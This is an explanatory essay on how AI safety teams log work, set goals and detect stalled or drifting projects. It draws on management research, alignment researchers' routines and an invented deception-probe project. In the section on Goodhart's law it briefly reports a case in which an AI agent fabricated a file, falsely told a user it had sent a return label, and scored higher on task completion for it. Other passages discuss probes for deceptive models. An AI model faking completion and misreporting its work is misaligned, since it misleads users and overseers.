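# How AI safety research teams track and report progress

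## What progress tracking in research has to detect

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for instance by deceiving users or evading human control. Small teams do much of it, at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits and at universities. They keep logs, send each other updates, set weekly or quarterly goals, and write reports for their funders. Factories and software companies have similar routines, but people there can usually tell whether a job is finished, while researchers often can't. Research teams therefore need to know which routines show early that a project isn't making progress, and whether setting goals makes researchers more productive at all. Much of the best evidence on both questions comes from outside AI safety, and some of it doesn't apply well to the field.

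### Why research is harder to track than production

A manager can check work by watching how people do it or by measuring what they produce. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, sorted workplaces by which of these checks is possible. In a tin-can factory everybody understands the process, so a supervisor who sees each step done correctly knows the cans are good without inspecting them. A boutique can't write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but it can count its sales and markdowns. The Apollo moon programme allowed both checks. A corporate research laboratory allows neither, because no list of steps leads reliably to a discovery, and it may take ten to fifty years to see what a discovery was worth. Ouchi argued that such laboratories rely instead on hiring people who already hold the right values, and on rituals like seminars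 and journal articles. This kind of evaluation is slow, and a group can drift far off course before anyone corrects it.

Ouchi reasoned from examples and did not measure anything. AI safety teams also have an advantage over the laboratory he described, because they can often get a quantitative result in an afternoon. Getting any assurance that the result matters takes longer.

Percentages of completion don't help much in research, because nobody knows the result in advance. A builder who has finished six of ten floors is roughly 60% done. But a researcher who has run six of ten planned experiments may be finished, because the sixth showed that the idea doesn't work, or may have just learned that the project needs thirty.

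A failed experiment can therefore be progress, though many aren't. Usually a failure rules out one way of carrying out an idea and leaves many others. It is much more useful when the team works out why it happened, because the reason may rule out the others too. A failure can also be useful to another team. For example, probes are small classifiers that use a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) to predict things such as whether the model is lying. Earlier in 2026, Cooney and colleagues tried probes on models with a hidden goal and found the probes ineffective. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) then used the same setting as a hard test for their own probes, which did well. A report on the earlier project that recorded only "did not work" would have left out the setting's value as a test.

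Then there is the problem that the person reporting usually knows most about the work. Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, treated this as a contract between an owner of capital and a better-informed agent. Innovation projects fail often, run through several stages, throw up events nobody foresaw, and resemble no other project closely enough for a comparison. In Holmström's simplest model the payoff is the agent's effort plus random noise with variance σ². If r is the agent's aversion to risk and effort e costs ke²/2, the best share of the payoff to give the agent is

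a = 1 / (1 + rkσ²).

As the noise grows, the share shrinks towards zero, because a lucky project looks like a well-run one and rewarding the result mostly rewards luck. The model's remedy is closer monitoring, which is difficult in research because the monitor often has to rely on what the researcher tells them. Unlike an adviser on a flat fee, a researcher whose reputation depends on the project has a reason to distort the truth, which is one source of overly positive status reports.

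### Four things a report can count

Activity is the work itself, such as hours spent, experiments run and code written. Outputs are what the work produces, such as papers, datasets and tools. Knowledge gained is what the team now has good reason to believe and didn't before, including that an idea is wrong. For a safety team, the effect on the final goal is whether its work makes AI systems safer. A report can show a large increase in any of the first three with little change in the next.

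The gap between activity and outputs is easiest to see in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, as they took up AI coding tools. With all generations of tool in use, commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the total use of newly launched apps did not rise. The most likely reason is that people still had to review and ship the code. Research findings are harder to recognise than software releases, but safety researchers also write a lot of code, and a large number of commits in a week is weaker evidence of progress than it was in 2021.

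Theoretical computer science now has the same difficulty at the next step, between outputs and knowledge. STOC, a leading conference in the field, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of its last two editions and lists 1,665 for 2027. Many of those papers may well contain correct new theorems that benefit the field, but their authors may learn very little. A team that can't explain its own result is badly placed to choose the next experiment.

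Knowledge can also grow without helping anyone. The economic model in *A Quest for Knowledge* defines the value of knowledge as how much it improves decisions, which is a strict but fair standard for work meant to prevent harm. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for false claims by AI agents. It reached an AUROC of 0.979, which is the chance that it scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This shows that the activations carry a signal. But when set to flag 1% of innocent turns, the probe caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). The AUROC looks more impressive, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the probe as a monitor would need the share of deceptive runs it caught.

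The effect on the final goal is the hardest of the four to observe, because the AI systems that most worry safety researchers may not exist yet. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggests working back from that goal to choose a proxy task that researchers can measure today, where success would be evidence of progress toward the goal.

### An invented project that stalls and then drifts

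In an invented example, four researchers have twelve weeks to find out whether a probe on a model's internal activations can detect deceptive answers. They plan to spend two weeks collecting 2,000 labelled answers, then train the probe and, by the end of week six, test it on kinds of deception that were not in its training data.

In week three the software that saves the activations starts crashing. One person rewrites the storage code and another moves the job to different machines. The other two wait for data and tidy the plotting scripts. In every weekly update, the team lists a dozen finished tasks and says the activations will be ready in a day or two. After three weeks of this, the team knows no more about deception than it did at the start. This is a stall, in which work continues but the main question is no closer to an answer. Some of the repair work was unavoidable, but the team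 wasted time by not asking, after the first bad week, whether a smaller model that the old software could handle would give a rough answer in the meantime.

A research project drifts when its work gradually moves away from the question it set out to answer, without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a team gets its probe running in week six. The probe scores 0.99 on a held-back part of the team's own dataset and 0.61 on a dataset from another group. Somebody reads through the errors and sensibly fixes forty wrong labels. The team then brings in a second labeller, adds new categories and writes a guide to borderline cases. By week twelve, the probe project has become a dataset project with 9,000 well-labelled answers, and the team has never gone back to the other group's dataset.

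The invented scores are plausible. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. But a standard probe trained on simple facts scored 0.374, worse than chance, on one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure.

The team's excuse is also plausible. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the main bottleneck in this field is a shortage of examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. For example, it is unclear whether a model that lies after being told to play a liar is deceiving anyone. A team could justifiably spend twelve weeks on that question alone.

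Dataset work is not in itself a sign of a problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a set of 163,016 transcripts partly to test whether more training data keeps improving a probe in unfamiliar settings. They trained probes on increasingly large slices of the set and tested each one on agents carrying out hidden side tasks, and the scores improved. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on small sets of simple facts and found that the choice of facts explained 2.5% of the variation in performance, while the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6%. I don't think these results conflict, because Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the size of a very broad collection, while Natarajan and colleagues varied which simple facts went into a narrow one.

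The hypothetical team could have found out which case it was in within a day by training on a quarter, half, and all of its data and checking whether the score on the other group's dataset changed.

Drift is also a change that nobody decided to make. If the four had met in week seven, agreed that labels were the real obstacle and told their funder, the same six weeks would have been a change of plan, perhaps a good one, since exploration can be productive. *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific labs allocate resources, used simulations to estimate what would have happened if the labs had not explored. It found that the quantity of their output and their citations would both have fallen substantially.

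### Who reads what, and why

Research teams commonly use five tools to detect these things. The tools differ mainly in who reads them and what the reader can do next. The intervals below are typical but vary by team.

| Instrument | Who reads it | How often | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress update: a short message on what was done, what comes next and what is in the way | Teammates, supervisor | Daily to weekly | Whether to help, or to change this week's work |
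| Research log: a running dated record of experiments, results and interpretations | The researcher, later the team | Written during the work, read as needed | What to run next, and whether to trust an old result |
| Milestone: a result or deliverable expected by a stated date | Team and its lead | Every few weeks | Whether to continue, change course or stop |
| Objectives and key results (OKRs): a qualitative objective with a few measurable results, scored at the end of the period | Team and managers | Often quarterly | Where to put people next |
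| Status report: a formal statement of whether a project is on course | Manager, funder or board | Quarterly to yearly | Whether to keep paying, or to step in |

Anyone who read three of the invented team's updates in a row would have noticed the stall, because the "next" line never changed. The drift would have been much harder to see, since each update truthfully described useful work. A milestone could have revealed it, depending on the wording. The team would have marked "dataset finished" as a success, but would have had nothing to enter for "score on another group's dataset". It would have scored quarterly OKRs only as the twelve weeks ran out. A funder who read that the team had labelled 9,000 answers would probably have been pleased.

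### Goodhart's law and the two costs of tracking

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height goes with skill only up to a point, so the tallest team isn't the best one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure misses the goal by a very wide margin. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the size of the miss are independent, and found that the conclusion still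 holds where extreme values of both are rare.

Zhang and colleagues describe a small case of the harmful kind, in which an AI agent couldn't forward a return label, so it made up a text file, sent that instead, and told the user it had sent the printable label. This agent got a higher task-completion score than one that admitted the failure.

Every form of tracking takes time. If the four invented researchers each spend an hour a day on updates, meetings and write-ups, they use 240 hours over the project, or six weeks of one person's work. The stall kept two people waiting for three weeks, which also adds up to six person-weeks, so the reporting would have to prevent the whole stall to save as much time as it takes. The drift used up twenty-four person-weeks, so catching it with a quarter of that time left would be enough. STOC accepts a much larger total to check understanding. Its *Author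 Video Instructions* require a talk of 20 to 30 minutes with each paper, so the 1,665 submissions on the list imply at least 555 hours of recordings, which reviewers don't have to watch.

The other problem is that tracking shifts effort towards work that looks good in a report. Ouchi held that no organisation can measure its employees without affecting them, and that the more obvious the measurement, the more they resent it. Holmström argued that when people have some tasks that are easy to measure and others that are hard, rewarding the measurable ones will draw effort away from the rest. For example, researchers may favour labelling a dataset, which grows by a countable amount every week, over working out why a probe fails on somebody else's data, which may produce nothing to report for a month.

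## Daily updates, weekly meetings and research logs in alignment projects

Several people who run AI safety projects have published their routines for tracking them, though hardly anyone has measured whether the routines work. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) gives one of the fullest sets of rules. Ethan Perez works at Anthropic and also supervises projects outside the company, often by people new to research. His rules are meant for highly experimental work on language models, excluding interpretability, the study of a model's internals. Most would still suit the invented probe team, because its experiments also give results within a day.

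### Perez's rules for projects he supervises

After every full day of work, each person posts an update in the project's Slack channel. "Last" covers what they worked on and how it went, "Next" covers what they plan to do, and "Blockers" covers anything slowing them down, including doubts and worries. Perez skims these posts and often doesn't reply. He wants them because the weekly meeting would otherwise be his main chance to save someone time. If he sees from a post that someone is working on something unimportant, or is more stuck than he expected, he can help or suggest dropping the task.

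This protects well against a stall like the probe team's, where the "Next" line never changed. A single unmet plan means little, though, because researchers often miss short-term goals. The "Blockers" line works less well for people who are embarrassed about being stuck. Perez asks collaborators to tell him more than feels necessary, because otherwise he spends a lot of effort trying to guess where they are stuck, often without success.

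He also wants each post about an experiment to include its full context, because he follows many projects and forgets the details. One or two missing facts can make a result impossible to interpret. He may not see the clarification for another twelve hours, so a careless message can delay the project by a day.

The weekly meeting is for judging the research itself. People bring plots and tables, a ranked list of proposed next steps, and questions they want answered. Perez recommends plots because supervisors who look at actual results notice problems they would miss in a general discussion. He recommends a ranked list because the others at the meeting know less about the project and can reorder a list more easily than they can come up with one. The meeting can expose a missing control, a badly chosen metric or a wrong priority. In week seven, a supervisor of the probe team might have seen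 "hire a second labeller" ranked above "retest on the other group's dataset" and swapped them.

That only works if the retest is on the list. Perez usually lets the people running the experiments decide what to present, so a problem none of them has noticed may never come up. Chua and Hughes suggest a partial remedy in *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*. Both came through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with established ones, and Hughes works under Perez. Their first slide recaps the last meeting's conclusions and agreed next steps, which makes it awkward to skip a step without explanation. They also recommend slides on the current story of the paper, updated whenever the results change it. If the probe team's story had changed from "probes can detect new kinds of deception" to "here is a better dataset", somebody would probably have asked who decided on the change.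 All the slides go into one running deck, newest first, so earlier ones are easy to find.

Chua at first needed one to two days a week to make such slides and now needs half a day. He thinks the time is worth it, partly because he often notices while making a slide that his error bars are too wide or that he is missing a control. A commenter on the post objected that nobody should spend an hour to save the audience five minutes.

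Perez also asks for a one-to-one conversation every four weeks, even when there is nothing to discuss. These conversations are meant to catch problems that nobody knew to look for and that people wouldn't raise in front of the group, which might include a conflict with a collaborator or a suspicion that the project is pointless. He finds that people book too few of these meetings, and one of his mentees made the same complaint about other mentees in the comments. At MATS, a separate research coach deals with many such problems, since the default meeting with a mentor lasts thirty minutes and covers only the research.

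Perez designed the daily routine for junior collaborators, who need more help choosing what to do next. With experienced people, such as those with two or more first-author papers, he is happy with weekly meetings and occasional messages. Experienced researchers can probably get out of a stall sooner, but it is less clear that they drift less. Each step of a drift tends to look sensible to the person taking it, and fewer people see the steps under the looser rules.

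### What a research log needs to contain

Daily posts get buried in the channel within a week or two. To keep a more lasting record, Perez often starts a document when he begins running experiments and adds plots, statistics and his own observations as the results come in. He keeps it for his own reference, uses it in weekly meetings and sends it to other people. If the log is very detailed, he may write a cleaner version for others, but he advises against spending much time on that unless many people will read it.

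John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, adds a regular review to his daily log. *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020) gives advice he first wrote for new researchers in 2017. According to the extracts in *Stop and review*, he records his work, ideas and results every day, and every one or two weeks condenses the entries into a summary of findings, insights, code progress and next steps. He then checks the previous week's review to see whether he followed through, as *How to create loops for AI Research* describes. Without that check, a researcher can keep a log for months and not notice that the same next step keeps reappearing.

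*Value of weekly reports*, a University of Cambridge note for doctoral students, argues for recording failures too. A student may later have to justify in a paper why they didn't take some approach, or may get stuck and want to return to one they left unexplored.

Entries in a research log have to be comparable for a reader to see later that a question has shifted. Repeating the project's main question in the same words each time helps, because a team that has drifted will find it increasingly hard to connect its experiments to that question. The team should also write down what it expects before running an experiment, since almost any result can seem unsurprising afterwards. The log should describe the setup in enough detail for someone else to repeat the run.

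Results need a measure of uncertainty. For a proportion p measured on N examples, Chua and Hughes use the standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

and multiply it by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. By this formula, the *AgentDecept* probe's catch of 7 in 37 deceptive runs is uncertain by about 12.6 percentage points either way. If a new version caught 10 of 37, the team should not record that as progress. Chua and Hughes warn that the formula leaves out other sources of variation, such as random seeds and the wording of prompts.

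The entry should separate the result from its interpretation, so that a later reader can accept the number but reject the explanation. It should end with the team's current estimate of its chance of success. Here is an entry the hypothetical probe team could have written in week seven, after correcting its forty labels.

| Part of the entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Main question | Can a probe detect kinds of deception that were not in its training data? |
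| This experiment | Does the score on the other group's dataset rise as we train on more of our own answers? |
| Expected beforehand | Yes, from about 0.55 with 500 answers to 0.61 with all 2,000 |
| Setup | Same model, layer and code version as last week's run; corrected labels; tested on 400 of the other group's answers, half of them deceptive |
| Result | AUROC of 0.60 with 500 answers, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.61 with 2,000, each uncertain by about 0.06 either way |
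| Interpretation | No sign that more answers of the same kind help, though the test is too small to rule out a gain of a few hundredths. The probe may be reacting to the wording of our instructions. |
| Chance of reaching 0.80 on the other group's data by week twelve | 30% (last week 55%) |
| Next step | Reword the instructions in five ways and retrain, one day. If the score stays below 0.65, discuss changing the question. |

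The experiment failed, but the team learned more from it than from the next five weeks of labelling. If the team had kept writing such entries while labelling, the percentage would have stayed the same each week, which is a reasonable cue to stop and talk. The percentage is still only a guess, and a team that wants to look good can inflate it.

### Ben Kuhn's playbook for large projects

Perez's rules are for projects with a handful of people. Ben Kuhn (2025) describes in *How I've run major projects* how he has coordinated much larger ones at Anthropic, some of which took him six or more hours a day. His main tool is a plan that lists every step to the goal as concretely as possible. By comparing the work with the plan, he can tell when to ask for more people, cut the scope or warn others. He thinks large projects very often fail because people become alarmed too late.

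In one case, his team was preparing to release a new implementation of a model and listed all the work it expected to do before launch. The list showed three months ahead that time would be very tight, and another team lent it someone who sped up the work. The team still finished in a rush because it had badly underestimated a few parts, hadn't dared to add enough slack, and hadn't checked its progress against the plan often enough.

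Kuhn keeps everything important about a project in a single document, with the goal at the top, followed by who is working on it, intermediate goals with dates, meeting notes and the biggest open questions. Newcomers can catch up by reading it, and people elsewhere in the company can check on the project without asking. Once a week, the person responsible also sends a wider audience a short update on how the project is going, what has changed and what comes next. Kuhn bans the phrase "we worked on X" from these updates and asks what the team accomplished or learned instead. Under that rule, the probe team's list of a dozen finished tasks in week four would have shrunk to almost nothing, and its funder or supervisor would have seen that the project had stalled. He estimates that the system takes under an hour to set up, then thirty minutes of meetings and fifteen to thirty minutes of writing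 a week, in addition to the work of coordinating people.

Kuhn's examples are mostly engineering projects, such as fixing a computer cluster's network or getting a training run started, which have a clearer end point than most research. He says that many research projects are hard to plan more than a couple of weeks ahead, and that later milestones should be vaguer or left out. He often states them as probabilities, such as a 75% chance that a technique works. The percentage in the invented log entry follows the same idea.

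The list of open questions probably carries over to research better than the plan does. In one of Kuhn's projects, engineers at a company supplying computing power spent time on the wrong improvements because Anthropic had given them an outdated benchmark. They were presumably making progress by that benchmark, so a schedule alone wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

The probe team needed both dated milestones and checks against its research question. The software crashes in weeks three to five were an engineering problem, and with a plan that included "activations saved by the end of week three", the team would have noticed the delay within days. The labelling that began in week seven wasn't behind schedule, so to catch that problem, someone would have had to check whether the labels were still helping to answer the question at the top of the project document.

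### Anthropic's Slack notebooks

Anthropic also has a much looser kind of log. Amol Avasare, its head of growth, described it on the Lenny's Newsletter podcast in April 2026. Every employee, including chief executive Dario Amodei, has a personal "notebook" channel on Slack that colleagues can join. People post what they are thinking about and what is working, and staff in other departments can read researchers' notebooks. Once, an employee who disliked something Amodei had said at a company meeting complained in Amodei's notebook, and a long debate followed.

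Avasare thinks the notebooks help prevent drift in company culture. Anthropic was hiring quickly, and he worried that new staff would bring other companies' habits. He used his notebook to tell new engineers to be comfortable passing up some revenue.

Researchers seem to post experiments in their notebooks. Kuhn asks people to copy notebook posts and experiment write-ups into the project's channel, so that others don't have to follow many notebooks. Avasare admits that it is easy to get lost in them. An open notebook lets many people notice that a colleague is stuck, but nobody in particular has the job of reading it, whereas Perez at least skims every update. Neither Kuhn nor Avasare describes a case where a notebook exposed a stalled project. Digital Today, summarising a Business Insider article on the interview, sensibly points out that how an organisation responds to the issues people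 raise may matter more than the openness itself.

### Logs and summaries written by AI

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, also reads the notebooks. Avasare agreed with his interviewer that they provide context for the AI agents employees use. He added that some internal documents now include a request to check with a named person before editing, because Claude relies on them. An error in a log can therefore spread further than it used to.

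The best first-hand account of AI-written logs in research is *tips on leveraging ai for empirical research*, by a researcher working mostly with Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. The researcher posts rough ideas in a Slack lab-notes channel that an agent can read. The agent runs an experiment from start to finish on a rented computer and writes a report on it. The researcher reviews and edits the report, then adds it to a permanent collection that later agents can use to catch up. Each report covers one main result, which comes first, followed by enough detail to understand the experiment and then the interpretation.

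This researcher now spends more time reviewing the agents' work than on anything else. The agents' reports tend to include too many unimportant details. For a complex experiment, the researcher asks for a single code file that reproduces the main result, then reads and runs it. The researcher gives most results only a quick check for serious mistakes, and checks them more fully if something else comes to depend on them. This is reasonable for exploratory work, where most results lead nowhere, but it means the collection mixes checked and unchecked findings. A team working this way should mark in each entry whether a person has verified it.

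Chua found flaws in his experiments while making slides about them, and a researcher who only approves an agent's slides could miss such flaws. But many people dislike writing logs and stop after a few weeks, and a log written by an agent is better than none.

AI tools can also summarise what people have already written. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which follows Slack conversations and flags updates without being asked (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate*). The most detailed example of its use comes from Anthropic's own marketing. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes an employee who asked for a report on every product problem business customers had raised in the past week. In about 50 minutes, Claude condensed roughly 120 findings into 23 open issues and 14 resolved ones. When the employee asked it to check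 its work, it found 15 more.

If those 15 were all genuine, the first report contained at most 71% of the issues. Todorova presents the case as a success, and it may well have been one, since the employee estimated the job would have taken a person at least a week. But nobody did it by hand for comparison, and the task was to collect customer complaints, which are easier to recognise than drift in a research project. A supervisor who read only the first version of such a summary could easily miss an important blocker. The page for Avasare's interview, *Head of Growth (Anthropic)*, also mentions that he uses Cowork, another Anthropic product, to find misalignment between teams in Slack, which is closer to looking for drift.

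None of these accounts compares AI summaries with human reading as a way to spot stalled research. It seems promising to use a model for the narrow task of comparing each week's "Next" lines with those from the previous month and listing the ones that recur. Supervisors rarely do this dull work themselves, and they can check the list in a minute.

### SCORE, short status meetings in a computer science group

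The routine with the most data behind it comes from outside AI safety. Michael Hicks and Jeffrey Foster ran a group of about ten doctoral students in programming languages at the University of Maryland. *Adapting Scrum to Managing a Research Group* (Hicks and Foster, 2010) explains that they used to see each student once or twice a week for half an hour or an hour. These meetings were too long for a student with little to report and too short for one with a hard technical problem. A struggling student might wait a week to tell them, try their advice for another week, and then need a third week of frequent meetings to recover.

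From 2006 they adapted Scrum, a method that software teams use, and called the result SCORE. The whole group meets standing up for fifteen minutes on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Everyone, including the professors, says what they have done since the last meeting, what got in the way and what they will do next. Nobody discusses technical details. A student who needs a longer conversation arranges one, often for right after the meeting, and it can last anywhere from fifteen minutes to three hours.

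After about a year and a half, Hicks and Foster surveyed 13 students, of whom 8 remembered the old system and rated both. On a five-point scale, the median rating rose by 2.5 points for contact with other students, 2 points for contact with other professors, and only half a point for contact with their own adviser. None of the eight rated SCORE below the old system on any question, including those about productivity and the quality of their research.

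Hicks and Foster also say they can now spot trouble within a day or two, or after a couple of meetings. That is plausible for a student who gets stuck on a Monday, but one who gets stuck on a Thursday has a meeting on Friday and no second one until Tuesday, five days after the trouble began. This is still much faster than two or three weeks, but they were giving an impression and didn't time any cases.

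The survey is weak evidence that SCORE makes research more productive. It had no control group, and students were rating their own advisers' idea, comparing it from memory with a system from at least a year and a half earlier. Several students credited part of the improvement to other changes, such as a weekly lunch and shared offices. Nobody counted papers or finished projects before and after SCORE began. Controlled trials of progress monitoring exist, but mostly for goals outside research.

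Hicks and Foster rejected written updates, which Perez uses, as a permanent solution. They argue that people ignore emailed reports, feel less accountable for them, and hesitate to send a small question to everyone. Kuhn's experience partly supports them. His first team at Anthropic began with daily written updates and switched to live meetings twice a week, which were better at giving the team a shared understanding. Perez, though, supervises many projects at once, with people in other time zones, and can skim ten posts in the time it takes to join one call. For a team in one building, a short meeting is probably better. It takes each person 45 minutes a week, or nine hours in total for the twelve people who typically came.

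### Whether frequent reporting interrupts deep work

A common objection is that these reporting practices suit people who run experiments but harm those who need days of uninterrupted thought. Perez advises his collaborators to keep most experiments under about sixteen hours, so that they can run one overnight and look at it in the morning. A daily post fits easily into that schedule, but someone trying to prove a theorem about AI systems may think for two weeks before having anything to show.

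SCORE is some evidence against the strongest version of this objection, because students in the group worked on proofs, and anyone could report that nothing had changed. Eight of the 13 students saw no real drawbacks. But one said that under the old weekly goals, they could set aside a day or two for vague ideas that might lead to a new project, which felt impossible with three meetings a week. The professors insisted that exploring was fine to report, but the student thought only senior students would dare to say it.

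The problem in that case was pressure to have something presentable, which shorter meetings wouldn't have removed. Hicks and Foster saw a similar effect when they tried monthly sessions where every student gave a fifteen-minute talk. Students had to present results that weren't ready, the others got bored, and the group stopped holding the sessions after a couple of months.

For theoretical work, a weekly written update is probably enough. Instead of results, it can describe which approach the person tried, where it failed, and whether the failure seems to affect the whole idea or just one version of it. This would still show when someone is stuck, since a theorist who can't name a new obstacle after three weeks probably needs to talk it through with someone. Researchers also need some protected time to explore. Schulman recommends spending one day a week on something completely different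 from the main project, and a Maryland student suggested a side project that people would report on only once a week.

Perez's exemption for experienced people doesn't solve this problem, because the junior students in the Maryland group felt unable to admit to exploring, and Perez still asks junior people to post every day. A supervisor who wants junior students to explore may have to set a day when nobody expects an update.

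## Weekly goals compared with results in one research group

If researchers often miss short-term goals, a supervisor needs to know roughly how often before drawing conclusions from a miss. For nine months, one small group tracked how often its members missed their goals. Kaley Brauer, a member of the group and a physics graduate student at MIT, published the results in *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies* (2021).

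### What the group recorded

In the summer of 2020, two postdocs, four graduate students and two undergraduates began meeting every week to support each other. Each person listed the tasks they meant to finish that week and guessed how many hours each task would take, then reported what had happened. They left out meetings and lectures, whose length they already knew. By the following spring they had recorded 559 tasks.

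The group finished 53% of its weekly goals in the planned week. On average, a task took 1.7 times as many hours as expected, and the median was 1.4. A few large overruns raised the average, including two coding tasks and one writing task that took more than ten times the estimate.

Coding and writing were the least predictable kinds of work. Coding tasks took 2.8 weeks on average and writing tasks 3.4. About 10% of them took more than two months, and one coding task took 31 of the 35 weeks in the record. The group almost always finished problem sets and volunteer work on time, but those tasks nearly always had deadlines set by someone else. AI safety researchers spend much of their time coding and writing, often with no outside deadline until a paper is due, so 53% may overestimate what they would achieve.

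Senior researchers weren't much better at predicting how long their work would take. Postdocs, graduate students and undergraduates all took about 1.4 times as long as they expected most commonly. The undergraduates finished on time most often, though more of their tasks were coursework with short deadlines. People also improved little with practice. The four who took part for the full nine months finished 47% of their tasks on time in the first three months, 59% in the next three and 51% in the last three, though their estimates of hours improved slightly.

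The eight members chose to join a weekly goals group during a pandemic and reported their own hours. Such people may be unusually organised, or they may join because they keep missing their goals. Brauer's paper is dated 1 April and written as comedy, but the record seems genuine, and the other seven members agreed to its release.

The unfinished tasks are a bigger problem for the numbers. At the end, 96 of the 559 tasks (17%) had no completion date, and about half of these were coding tasks. The averages in weeks must exclude them because their durations are unknown, so the true averages are probably longer. Brauer doesn't specify whether the 53% of tasks finished on time is a share of all 559 or only of the 463 with completion dates. If it is a share of the 463, the group finished only 44% of all its planned tasks on time.

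Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *How do people plan digitally*, handled this problem better with a much larger record. They followed 24,265 tasks that 957 people entered in a daily planner app over six weeks. Users completed 49.5% of the tasks, abandoned 32.0% and still had 18.5% open when the study ended. The researchers treated the open tasks as having an unknown outcome instead of dropping them, and estimated on that basis that people complete 55.8% of tasks within ten days and abandon 42.4%.

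Most of these were everyday tasks, many of them lasting under an hour, so the resemblance to Brauer's 53% may be a coincidence. The study's more useful finding is that people tended to abandon a task by never touching it again, whereas a task they kept rescheduling was slightly more likely to get done. (The rescheduling result is less certain because the app moves recurring tasks forward automatically.) A supervisor who looks only for goals that reappear every week would therefore miss the ones people drop without comment.

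### What a supervisor can infer from a missed goal

Suppose that sound projects miss 47% of their weekly goals, as Brauer's group did, that stalled projects miss 90%, and that one project in ten is stalled. The 90% and the one in ten are assumptions chosen for illustration, and the 47% comes from individual people's tasks and not from whole projects. If the misses are independent, the chance that a project is stalled after k misses in a row is

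P(stalled) = (0.1 × 0.9ᵏ) / (0.1 × 0.9ᵏ + 0.9 × 0.47ᵏ).

One missed weekly goal raises the chance that a project is stalled from 10% to about 18%, and three in a row raise it to about 44%. In an organisation with twenty projects, two of them stalled, a rule of "three misses in a row" would flag about 1.5 of the stalled projects and 1.9 of the sound ones over a given three weeks. That evidence is too weak to justify cancelling a project. But a conversation takes half an hour, and the invented probe team's stall used up six person-weeks, so asking about the project is worthwhile even after one or two misses.

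A goal the team meets is stronger evidence than one it misses. On the same assumptions, a single success lowers the chance of a stall from 10% to 2%, because stalled projects rarely meet their goals. This only works if the goals are about the main question. A supervisor who applied the formula to the probe team's labelling targets would have become more and more confident that all was well. Brauer jokes that anyone who wants a better completion rate can pad the list with easy tasks or tasks they have already done. Some members of the group preferred goals like "work on research for 5 hours" to goals like "solve research problem in 5 hours". Time-based goals may be easier on the researcher, but someone who is stalled can keep meeting them indefinitely.

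The calculation also goes wrong because misses are not independent. A task that slips this week is usually on next week's list, and whatever delayed it is often still there. Brauer's data show this fairly clearly. If tasks had an independent 47% chance of being missed each week, only about 0.2% would still be unfinished after eight weeks, but about 10% of coding and writing tasks took more than two months. Coding and writing tasks slip more than others, but even a 60% chance each week would leave under 2% unfinished.

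If instead a sound project misses its first goal 47% of the time, and has an 80% chance of missing the next one after any miss, about 10% of tasks will be unfinished after eight weeks. In this scenario, stalled projects still have a 90% chance of missing each weekly goal.

| Misses in a row | Chance of a stall if misses are independent | Chance of a stall if misses carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
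| 2 | 29% | 19% |
| 3 | 44% | 21% |

In the right-hand column, the second and third misses add almost nothing. The 80% is probably too high, because some of the tasks that went on for months may themselves have stalled. The true figure is likely between the two columns.

A supervisor should therefore pay more attention to the cause of missed goals than to their number. The probe team's three bad weeks all came from the crashing storage software, so they were closer to one piece of evidence than to three. That problem was serious because the team couldn't test any probe without saved activations. If a plotting script had been late for the same three weeks instead, the project could have been healthy.

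### Steinhardt's alternative

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, suggests in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) that researchers instead track their uncertainty about a project and try to reduce it as fast as they can. Before working this way, he had made little progress for over a year. Afterwards, he finished a project every four months on average. This is one person's experience, and he says other changes contributed.

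He used to do the easy parts of a project first, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan, including the work he had finished. Doing the hardest part first isn't quite right either, because a step can be hard just because it is long and tedious. He recommends starting with the steps that give the most information per unit of time.

Imagine a project with two steps, both of which must succeed. Building a labelled dataset takes four weeks and has a 90% chance of working out. Checking whether a probe picks up any signal at all on unfamiliar kinds of deception takes one week, using somebody else's small dataset, and has a 50% chance. The team stops at the first failure. The expected time until it has either succeeded or failed is

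- long step first: 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 weeks
- short step first: 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.0 weeks.

In either order, the project has a 45% chance of success and takes five weeks if everything works. Doing the short step first saves time if that step fails. An ordinary project plan wouldn't show this difference because, as De Reyck and Leus point out in their work on research and development scheduling, project planning work has typically considered only the scenario in which the project succeeds.

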